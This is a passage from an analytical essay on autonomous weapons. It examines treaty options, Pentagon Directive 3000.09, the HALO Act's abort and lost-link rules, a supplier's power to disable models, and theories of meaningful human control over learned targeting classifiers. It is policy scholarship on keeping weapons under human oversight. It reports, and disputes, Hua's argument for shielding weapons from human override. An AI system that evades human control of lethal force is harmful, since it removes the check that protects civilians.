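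Treaty supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, where no single state could veto the text. Many governments were dissatisfied with Amended Protocol II in 1996, and Canada invited them to negotiate a ban on mines this way. Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions a decade later. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks on autonomous weapons elsewhere, and South Korea stressed the need to include all the major states.

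A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could require both an abort command and an automatic stop, set a maximum failure rate for each, and ban weapons that target people. Russia, which has probably already used drones that no operator can call off, would almost certainly stay out. It might join a CCW protocol, but only one with a deactivation clause it was willing to accept.

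## The safety switch in US policy and proposed law

The United States can require a safety switch on its own weapons without waiting for a treaty. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already contains rules for stopping autonomous weapons. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive. Three days later Senator Adam Schiff introduced the HALO Act, a bill that would turn stricter versions of the directive's rules into law.

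### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without congressional approval. It applies only to the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out when the current edition appeared that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones, or police and border agencies.

The central rule of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also explains how to get approval for a weapon that needs no operator once activated, so it does not guarantee a human in the loop. Officials often describe the rule as a promise to keep one there. According to a Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon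 official who worked on the 2023 edition, calls this kind of claim a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

The directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. Its rule on attacks that exceed their time or area limits and the ethical principle on deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways also concern stopping a weapon.

A munition like the Harpy might satisfy all of these requirements without a radio. Before launch, its crew could load a time limit and a boundary and switch functions on or off. The ethical principle is the hardest to reconcile with a munition that nobody can contact in flight, though the Pentagon could argue that an automatic stop is a form of deactivation.

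The 2023 edition of the directive added the limit on area to the 2012 edition's limit on time. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the Pentagon can no longer field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography.

Other changes loosened the wording. The 2012 edition required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended. The new edition requires them to provide "sufficient confidence" of this, which Scharre considers a softer requirement. It also dropped several references to "control". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. Human Rights Watch wanted to keep the word because control includes the physical act of preventing harm, which is the purpose of a safety switch, as well as the decision to do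 so.

### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment
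- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, also by targeting only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons now exempts more defensive weapons from senior approval. According to Scharre, the 2012 edition exempted a supervised weapon only if people were in the same place and could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 edition removed this condition, so the Pentagon can now put a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed ship without senior approval, even though a radio link may be the operators' only way to stop it.

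Scharre also noticed that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. A gun on an uncrewed boat could therefore be exempt even when firing at a single slow vessel that the gun's operator had plenty of time to examine.

Autonomous weapons that target people aren't exempt from senior approval, but the directive doesn't ban them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 edition, all three reviewing officials had to request a waiver, and it could not cover the legal review. Now any one of them can request it, and the waiver clause no longer excludes legal review. A separate paragraph still requires lawyers to review any autonomous weapon that the armed forces buy or modify.

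Outsiders cannot tell how well the process works. In 2019, seven years after the process began, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through it. In January 2023, an official declined to tell campaigners whether any had gone through it since.

### The order to update the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. No revised text appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 edition remains the best public guide to the rules. Some of the new rules may stay secret, because the memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

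The memorandum only hints at what the new directive will require. Its main aim is to speed up the adoption of AI, and it never mentions human judgment over the use of force. It does require military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An abort command would meet that definition, and retraining the model a week after it attacked the wrong vehicle might also meet it.

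A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. He was concerned about American troops and allies as well as the policy itself. He had good reason to be concerned about them, because the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 killed British and American airmen.

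### Which weapons the HALO Act covers

The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* takes much of its text from the directive. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. Its definition of AI, taken from an earlier law, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That definition is broad enough to include the Patriot's hand-written rules as well as learned classifiers.

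Tan describes the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select *and* engage targets without further intervention, but the bill adds to the confusion by including weapons that can identify, select *or* engage them. Under the bill's definition, a heat-seeking missile would count as autonomous even if a pilot had picked the target, because it engages the target by itself after launch.

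Because of this change, the bill's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons would cover very little. The bill exempts them from senior review only if they have no "capability to function as an autonomous weapon system", and on a literal reading almost any homing missile has that capability. The bill also leaves out the directive's sentence that classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous. Schiff probably didn't mean to require three senior officials to review every such missile, and changing "or" to "and" would solve most of the problem.

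The word "capability" is a sensible change because the directive's exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. A drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself could qualify as semi-autonomous if the Pentagon planned to use it only with an operator's approval. Under the bill, the drone's software would count regardless of how the Pentagon planned to use it.

The bill would require the Pentagon to name a "designated commander" for each attack or class of attacks, who exercises "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". This restores the word "control" and makes clear who answers for a mistake. But the bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. In a large war, that could be a four-star general, who would know far less about a particular truck than the captain who launched the drone.

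### Ending an attack under the bill

Section 3(c) of the bill requires a weapon to keep its attacks within a set time, area and group of targets. If it cannot, it must stop the attack until both an operator and a commander have evaluated the situation. The bill removes the directive's alternative of getting more input from the operator, so the weapon must stop first.

For example, a drone with permission to search a valley for 20 minutes might find a tank in the 19th minute that is two minutes' flight away. Under the directive, the drone could request more time from its operator while flying towards the tank. Under the bill, it would have to break off while the operator and commander assessed what had gone wrong and recommended changes. If it had only ten minutes of battery left, it might never resume. That would be reasonable if the limit protected a village, but excessive if the commander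 had simply underestimated the flight time.

Section 3(c) has a larger weakness, which it shares with all preset limits. An attack on a tractor mislabelled "tank" can appear to be within every limit, so nothing triggers a stop.

One part of the section also seems badly drafted. It requires the commander's independent review before a weapon takes "actions contravening applicable law". Read alone, this suggests that a commander could review an illegal attack and then let it proceed. The bill doesn't permit such attacks, because section 7 prohibits any use of AI that violates the law of armed conflict. Still, an outright ban in section 3(c) would have been clearer.

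Section 3(e) of the bill comes closest to requiring a safety switch. A weapon's design must provide "clear procedures" for trained operators to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions". The directive's version mentions only activating and deactivating functions. Adding "terminate" suggests that operators should be able to stop a function already under way.

However, the clause doesn't specify when the procedures must work. An army could write a clear procedure for disabling a munition on the launcher and have none for disabling it in flight. The word "all" is also a problem because it includes navigation. An operator who disabled every function of a flying drone would make it fall on whatever was below. An abort that cancelled the attack but left the steering on would be safer.

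Another part of section 3(e) may do more to secure an abort command. It requires the weapon to give operators timely feedback on its status, "in real time or near-real time", including on the quality and sufficiency of the data it relies on. A munition without a radio cannot do this after launch, so if the rule applies in flight, designers would have to fit a data link, which could also carry a stop command. The feedback could also help operators notice that snow or an unfamiliar landscape had made the classifier unreliable, if the software could detect the problem.

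### New targets after a lost link

Section 3(f) of the bill deals with weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose contact with their operators. It goes back to a rule in the first edition of the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Under that rule, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms could, after losing communications, attack only individual targets or specific groups that an authorised person had already selected. The rule did not cover autonomous weapons.

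The 2023 edition of the U.S. Department of Defense policy has no lost-link rule for either kind of weapon, though this changes less than it appears to. Under the 2012 edition, a semi-autonomous weapon that broke the rule could still go ahead with senior approval. Under the 2023 edition, a drone designed to pick new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs senior approval too. But the 2012 edition stated the design requirement directly, and engineers now have to work it out from the definitions.

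The current directive does not contain the rule. The HALO Act would restore it, extend it to autonomous weapons and remove the option of approving exceptions.

The extension comes with extra words that may weaken it. After losing contact, a weapon must not attack individual targets or specific groups that nobody selected beforehand, and the bill adds "general classes or specific types of targets" to the list. Suppose an operator selects "tanks" as a class before launch, and the drone loses its link and then finds a tank that nobody has seen. There are two ways to read the clause:

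- On the strict reading, the drone must hold its fire, because this tank is an individual target that no person selected.
- On the loose reading, it may attack, because the operator selected the class and the tank belongs to it.

The strict reading fits the clause's purpose as a "safeguard", the word used in its heading. But it makes the words about classes and types redundant, since every member of a class is also an individual target. Lawyers usually prefer a reading that leaves no words redundant, which favours the loose one. On that reading, a drone could search on its own for any vehicle its classifier labelled a tank, as long as someone had entered the word "tank" beforehand. Congress could remove the ambiguity by stating that selecting a class does not count as selecting its members.

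Even on the strict reading, a weapon may continue towards a target that a person chose before the link failed. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing contact, so they would comply, even though nobody could call off the attack if children walked up to the target.

It's also unclear whether the clause covers a weapon that never had a link. The later Russian V2U drones had no modem, and so no communications link to lose. An American manufacturer could argue that section 3(f) did not apply to a similar design. The requirement for real-time feedback is probably a stronger obstacle to such a weapon.

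### New reviews and exemptions under the bill

Section 4(d) of the bill would require a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "materially differ" from those already approved. The directive requires one if they "substantially differ" and the weapon falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. Because the bill drops the second condition, more updates would probably need review.

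Neither text explains whether retraining a classifier on new pictures changes its "algorithms". If it does, an army that retrains every week could need senior officials to approve each model twice, before development and before fielding. Otherwise, a retrained model that makes very different errors could be fielded without a review. A change in the model's measured behaviour would again be a better trigger for review than a change in its algorithms.

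Section 4(e) of the bill has almost the same four exemptions from senior review as the directive. The bill adds one useful restriction. A supervised weapon that defends a base or crewed platform needs the review if its firing zone includes a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure. Officials must then certify that the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects in cluttered surroundings.

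This restriction does not apply to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A gun protecting a crewed warship in a busy harbour would need the review, but the same gun protecting an uncrewed boat at the next pier would not. If the exemption is meant to protect people on board, the rule should be the other way round.

Section 10 exempts some weapons from most of the bill, including sections 3(c), 3(e) and 3(f). It exempts mines, as the directive does. It also exempts systems whose only purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets, an exemption that might cover a tool that produces lists of suspected militants for officers to approve.

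Another exemption covers systems that defend "exclusively" against incoming munitions and must react too quickly for a person to authorise each shot, provided that death or serious injury isn't reasonably foreseeable. The Phalanx should qualify when it fires only at incoming missiles. The Patriot probably would not, because it also shoots at aircraft. The bill lists "unmanned aircraft systems" as a separate exempt item. Schiff presumably meant defences *against* drones, but the printed text exempts drones themselves under the same conditions.

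These exemptions don't cover section 6, so even an exempt weapon would have to go through testing if it falls within the bill's scope. The main differences from the current directive are:

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | A designated commander has "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" |
| Weapon cannot stay within its limits | It ends the attack or asks the operator | It ends the attack until an operator and a commander have evaluated it |
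| Lost link | No specific rule | No attack on targets that nobody selected beforehand |
| Changes to an approved weapon | New review if the differences are substantial and outside the earlier approval | New review if the differences are material |
| Urgent military need | The deputy secretary can waive senior review | No waiver |
| Who can change the rule | The Pentagon | Congress |

### What the bill leaves out

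The bill sets no minimum time for an operator to react. Under Section 6, testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject the machine's recommendations. Because this is optional, a weapon could pass every required test without anyone checking whether its operator can stop it.

Lawmakers could fill the gap by setting a minimum decision time, such as five seconds between when an operator sees the target and the last moment a stop command would work. Testers could check this with a stopwatch, which makes it much easier to test than "timely" or "appropriate". It would also rule out the worst designs, such as a drone that dives as soon as it detects something.

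But five seconds is very short for a decision about whether to kill someone. People in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment had longer, and many still followed bad advice. The British inquiry estimated that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had far longer, so a five-second rule would not have saved that aircraft. A fixed minimum could even do harm if manufacturers treated it as the normal time to provide.

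The rule would have to account for simultaneous attacks, because ten drones attacking at once could each comply while leaving their shared operator half a second per target. A better version would require five seconds of one person's undivided attention for each attack, and longer for targets near civilians. It would need an exception for defences like the Phalanx, which may not be able to wait five seconds.

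The bill sets no reliability figure either, unlike the mine protocol, which sets a maximum failure rate for self-destruction. The bill would require the Pentagon's chief AI officer to help develop benchmarks for reliability and for how well people and machines work together. The directive already makes another official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Congress would have good reason to set a figure for the stop command, since engineers can test thousands of commands in a simulator. A single figure for classifiers would be harder to justify because their error rates depend so much on the place and the weather.

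The bill also does not require any particular device, and it does not mention an abort receiver, a separate circuit that can block firing, or a timer with its own power supply. Leaving out hardware lets designers choose the best method for each weapon, and a law that specified a radio receiver could soon be out of date. But the Pentagon's safety guide recommends an abort function separate from the AI software where feasible, and the bill could have required that without specifying the parts.

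Enforcement would depend mainly on Congress. The bill would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the Pentagon would then have another 180 days to review the weapons it already uses. It would have to "immediately cease all use" of any that it could not certify as compliant. But the same paragraph also calls for a justification, if there is one, for "continued use of the system pending remediation". An administration that wanted to keep a weapon in service would surely rely on the second phrase, and the bill sets no penalty for doing so.

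Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. By her description, the bill would stop the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. A ban on a use is easier to understand than the HALO Act's many design rules, but it depends more on commanders' behaviour, because a weapon that is used legally while an operator approves each attack could be used illegally after someone changes its mode.

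Schiff's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Lawmakers often pass such proposals by adding them to that bill, so parts of the HALO Act could become law without a separate vote. Congress was still considering additions to this year's bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

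### Whether a supplier may hold a switch

The company that makes a model may also be able to stop it. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can change it or cut off access. The directive and the HALO Act both require protection against interference by unauthorised parties, but neither settles whether a supplier counts as unauthorised.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

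The White House memorandum of June then applied the government's position to all companies. The Pentagon and intelligence agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also terminate contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

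On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

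The dispute combines two distinct powers: the power to set conditions in a contract, such as "not for autonomous weapons", and the technical power to alter or disable a model after delivery. The government's security argument is strong against the second. A company that could switch off a targeting system during a battle could endanger soldiers, and so could an enemy who broke into the company's computers. A supplier also sees far less of the battle than an operator does, so its switch would probably stop good and bad attacks alike.

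The argument is much weaker against contract terms. A company that refuses to sell a model for a certain use cannot disable anything the military has bought elsewhere. The government can also remove most of the technical risk by running a frozen copy on its own computers, which the supplier cannot reach. Small classifiers inside munitions already have to work this way when they have no communications link.

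The government's better argument against such terms is that decisions about the use of force should belong to elected officials and the officers under them, who answer to the public as a company does not. That is a good reason for Congress to write the limits, especially since a supplier's refusal protects nobody if a competitor accepts the contract. But until such a law exists, a supplier's terms may be one of the few outside limits on how the military uses the supplier's model. Removing a supplier's power to stop a weapon also does not give that power to the operator.

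### The military case against a statute

The White House argues that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents slowed the adoption of AI while competitors built autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. A law could add to the delay. The Pentagon can revise a directive in months if a new kind of jamming makes one of its rules dangerous, but Congress might take years to amend a statute. An enemy could also read the statute and plan around it.

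The objection about delay is weaker against the HALO Act's senior reviews, since the directive already requires most of them from the same officials. Congress also passes a defence bill every year, which gives it a regular chance to correct mistakes. The flexibility of a directive also lets the Pentagon remove safeguards without a vote. It dropped the 2012 lost-link rule that way in 2023, and could drop the requirement to end attacks outside set limits in the next edition.

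The best argument against section 3(f) is that if American drones cannot attack new targets without a link, an enemy can protect its mobile missile launchers by jamming the area around them. Fibre-optic cables do not reach far enough to solve this, and operators cannot select a launcher as a target beforehand if they do not know where it is. The strict reading of the clause would rule out a useful weapon, while the loose reading would allow it but leave nobody able to stop it from attacking a fuel lorry that resembles a launcher.

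Congress could reduce the conflict by allowing such searches only for military equipment that civilians do not use, in areas where commanders have good evidence that few civilians are present. It could also require senior approval for each type of weapon and a short time limit on each search. Some mistaken attacks would still happen, but fewer than under a general permission to search for anything on a target list.

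The Pentagon is moving faster than Congress. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to bring the military's drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the legislation the project's leaders want, they expect Hegseth to delegate the powers he already has. Even if the HALO Act became law on 1 January 2027, the Pentagon would have until late December to finish reviewing the weapons already in use, almost three months after the command is due to start work.

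## Whether human control survives when targeting is learned

Rules on human control assume that people can control a weapon that has learned from examples what a target looks like. Lawyers, engineers and campaigners disagree about whether they can, partly because they want control for different reasons. Amoroso and Tamburrini give three reasons. Control should stop a malfunction from killing civilians, ensure someone is accountable for an unlawful attack, and leave life-and-death decisions to people, as moral agents. An abort button could help with the first but do little for the other two.

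### An attack on an ambulance

An invented case illustrates the disagreement. A captain launches a loitering munition over a town to destroy army trucks that carry ammunition. Its vehicle classifier is frozen, its search ends after one hour, and an operator watching the video can abort an attack. After 40 minutes, the classifier gives a vehicle a score of 0.94 for "military truck", which is above the threshold, and the munition dives. The operator has 12 seconds to abort, sees a box with the expected label and lets the attack continue. The vehicle is an army ambulance with the same chassis as the trucks and a red cross on its roof. The attack kills the driver and two patients.

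International humanitarian law protects ambulances, and nobody involved wanted to attack one. Supporters of three of the four main positions disagree about whether people controlled this weapon. Supporters of the fourth think control matters less than how many civilians the weapon kills.

### A working override

The American law professor Peter Margulies would require a weapon to ask for human review in risky places, such as cities, and to let people override it at any time. Hua, who criticises this standard, notes that Margulies does not expect anyone to intervene when the machine does the job at least as well as a person. The idea is that someone who can stop an attack but lets it proceed has made a choice. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal controls the car in this sense, even though the pupil steers.

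Critics reply that being able to press a button isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that an operator may lack the information or the options to affect what matters morally, and quote the example of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, a paper on road traffic, draws on the political theorist Elke Schwarz to identify three common problems: operators know too little, have too little time, and can be misled by the way a system presents information. The US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, adds that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum for the quality of the human's involvement. He wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard and build it into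 several stages of a weapon's development and use.

Margulies could answer that the operator in the ambulance case needed a better override. With a sharper picture and a full minute, the operator would probably have seen the red cross. People can recognise an ambulance without understanding the classifier, and this is the best argument for a live switch on a weapon with a learned model. However, the argument applies only to visible mistakes. A sharper picture would not have revealed refugees under the canvas cover of a truck.

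### Limits fixed before launch

The United States puts more weight on what people decide beforehand. In March 2026, its delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The United States argues that commanders set the limits of a mission and lawyers review the weapon before anyone uses it.

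Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher on military targeting, set out the most detailed basis for this view in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She described how control in an ordinary air campaign is shared among the many people who choose objectives, study targets, estimate the harm to civilians and plan the flight. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, yet few people would say that the air force has lost control of the bomb. Mark Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. He argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use such a weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and that they are clearly at fault if they use it elsewhere.

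The comparison with the guided bomb is imperfect because analysts had examined the particular building before the pilot took off, whereas nobody had examined the ambulance. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and picking out the individual person or object. The captain could decide before launch that ammunition trucks in general were lawful targets. She could not pick out a vehicle that had yet to arrive, so the classifier did that part.

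Defenders of advance limits can reply that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that a commander can choose a place where a misidentification is very unlikely to hurt a civilian. On this view, the captain's mistake was sending the munition over a town. The Lieber Institute's commentary itself suggests that a loitering munition in a complex urban setting may need more human input than a defence against drones.

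Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject this reply even for a desert. They want a person to approve each attack on a crewed vehicle there, because the soldiers inside may be wounded or trying to surrender. This is a strong reason to keep a live link to the weapon when the target is a truck, but a much weaker one when the target is an unattended radar.

### A category that nobody can describe

The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and Schwarz all doubt that such arrangements give people enough control. In 2021 the ICRC objected to "the difficulties in anticipating and limiting" the effects of autonomous weapons, in a passage that Devitt (2023) quotes in *Meaningful human command*. Human Rights Watch wanted the Geneva text to require that people can predict and explain how the weapons work. For a learned classifier, the argument runs as follows:

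1. To control an attack, people must decide what the weapon may attack.
2. The captain decided on "military trucks", but the munition attacks anything whose image scores above the threshold for that label.
3. Nobody can say in advance which things those are.
4. Therefore nobody has fully decided what the weapon may attack.

A time limit only shortens the period in which the unknown category applies. An abort button helps only if the operator's judgment is better than the machine's. Hua quotes the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who holds that an operator cannot meaningfully intervene when the machine has more information than the operator or works too fast to control.

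Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the danger with a program that distinguished wolves from huskies. It did well on its test pictures, but it was detecting snow, because most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues had built in the flaw on purpose to see whether people would notice. Shaya's radar networks had similarly come to rely on the background, though no one intended it.

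One objection is that people cannot describe their own categories either. A sentry who recognises a truck at dusk could not write down the rule, and armies trust sentries because they have trained and tested them. Alan Schuller, another legal scholar whom Hua discusses, accordingly asks only whether a weapon's compliance with IHL is reasonably predictable. By this standard, people need to foresee only the behaviour that matters to the law.

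A sentry knows what an ambulance is for. If the enemy paints its ambulances a different colour, the sentry can still recognise one by its stretchers, and can ask somebody if in doubt. The classifier has only the patterns in its training pictures. Schuller's standard is reasonable, but it makes control depend on testing the weapon in conditions like those where it will be used. Opacity therefore does not in itself rule out human control, but it does mean that a commander who takes the weapon somewhere new loses most of the grounds for predicting what it will attack.

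### Results before control

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence before firing, and it does not act out of fear or revenge. Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", a program meant to block any attack that broke the rules written into it. Human crews do make terrible mistakes. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and destroyed it, killing 42 people.

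Arkin's governor would not have protected the ambulance, because a rule against attacking ambulances has no effect on a vehicle that the software has labelled a truck. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that Arkin himself listed "daunting problems" that engineers would have to solve first.

Hua goes further and argues that an override can lead to more deaths. In her example, a future weapon plans to strike target X, which would kill ten civilians. A supervisor finds this choice odd and switches to target Y, which looks more lawful but does more harm. (Hua writes that Y kills fewer than ten, but the argument works only if it kills more.) She calls this tendency "reverse automation bias" and concludes that the duty to take constant care of civilians could require designers to shield such a weapon from human control. Her standard requires that compliance with IHL be at least reasonably predictable,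 and that designers make it as likely as they can where feasible.

Part of her evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and found strong moves that people had overlooked. The analogy's main weakness is that AlphaGo Zero got a definite result after every game, while a weapon gets no signal about whether the man it killed was a civilian, which often nobody knows. Designers could train the weapon in a simulator, but then it would learn their assumptions about who counts as a civilian.

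A lower error rate per attack also does not guarantee fewer deaths. If a new weapon makes half as many mistakes per attack but is so cheap that an army attacks four times as often, total mistakes double. Supporters could fairly answer that this is an argument about how many attacks to launch, and that it applies to every accurate weapon.

Whether human input protects civilians or adds to the risk is an empirical question, as the results view rightly holds and Margulies himself says. Supporters of human control tend to neglect this. Hua sensibly proposes testing weapons with many different operators to find out. If tests showed that operators stopped more correct attacks than mistaken ones, keeping the override in its existing form would be hard to defend. So far nobody has published field evidence that a weapon with a learned classifier spares more civilians than a competent crew would.

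### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a way to judge these arguments without first deciding where in the process the human must be. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is truly their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first test, and a victim of brainwashing may fail the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both tests to actions that people carry out through machines.

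Their first condition is *tracking*. The system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". They borrow the term from Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. For the captain's munition, tracking requires two statements to be true:

- If a vehicle were an ambulance, the system would hold its fire.
- If it were an ammunition truck, the system would attack.

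Both statements are about what would happen across a wide range of situations, including different weather and older or newer vehicles, so one wrong attack does not prove that tracking has failed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for probabilistic systems and say that people must set a reasonable threshold for reliability. An attack on an ambulance is bad luck for the captain if the classifier mislabels one ambulance in 100,000, but if it mislabels three in ten because the training pictures contained no ambulances, it does not track her reasons.

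Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the "system" here includes people and procedures as well as the machine. A poor classifier could still be part of a system that tracks well if an alert operator reliably aborted attacks on ambulances. An abort button can therefore contribute to tracking, but only as much as its operator does.

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be the one at the controls when things go wrong. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

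Suppose the engineer who trained the classifier knew its training data included no ambulances, but assumed the captain's staff would keep the weapon away from hospitals. The captain knew she would answer for the attack, but she was told only that the classifier was "99% accurate". Neither meets both halves of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this division between programmers and commanders and conclude that nobody has meaningful control.

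The engineer could have changed that with one sentence telling the captain about the missing pictures. If she had then launched over the town anyway, the attack would trace to her. Control in this sense does not make an attack right, since a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon to gain an advantage is in control of it and is to blame.

Tracing is demanding in practice. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its power and accuracy, whether it can comply with IHL in that place, how closely people must supervise it, whether they can deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can judge all this just because a procedure tells them to.

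Kozlovski finds two gaps in the theory. It does not specify whether a commander who "understands" a system must know how it works, as an engineer would, or only how it usually behaves. Reasons also do not always favour one action. Two conscientious captains may disagree about whether to strike an ammunition truck parked beside an ambulance, and the requirement to track "the relevant human reasons" does not settle which captain a designer should make the weapon follow.

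### Changing the place, the link and the model

The risk to ambulances depends heavily on where the munition is used, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the classifier mislabels 30% of ambulances, and ten pass under the munition during an hour over a town. If it finds no truck first and nobody intervenes, the chance that it attacks an ambulance is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If an operator independently stops 43% of wrong attacks, as in the earlier example, and the munition resumes its search after each one, the chance falls to 85%. Over a desert where one ambulance passes every hundred hours, the chance during an hour's search is about 0.3% even without an operator.

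In this example, the choice of place therefore matters far more than the button. The result depends on the captain being right about the desert, and she may be wrong if the only road to a field hospital runs through it.

The four positions respond differently to such changes. The table starts with the original case and then alters one feature at a time.

| Position | Original case | Desert instead of town | Link lost | Model retrained, not retested |
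|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working override is enough | In control only if 12 seconds gave the operator a real chance | No change | Not in control | No change |
| Limits set before launch are enough | Doubtful, because ambulances are common | In control | No change | Not in control |
| An unknown category rules out control | Not in control | No change on a strict view, though the ICRC might accept it with other limits | No change | No change |
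| Results matter more than control | Acceptable only if it does better than human crews in towns | Easier to accept | No change, unless operators were preventing mistakes | Not acceptable until new tests |

Losing the link means losing human control only if that control depends on the override. People who rely on the override don't worry about retraining, because the button still works, but they should. Suppose the retrained model starts to label buses as trucks. The captain set limits based on tests of the old model, and the operator has learned to watch for that model's mistakes.

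Tracking and tracing help explain these results. Moving to the desert improves tracking by removing most of the situations in which the weapon would go wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about self-driving cars, which could be given separate lanes if they cannot cope with cyclists. Losing the link weakens tracking because the operator is no longer part of the system. Retraining without new tests mainly threatens tracing, because for a time nobody knows what the model can do.

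### The responsibility gap

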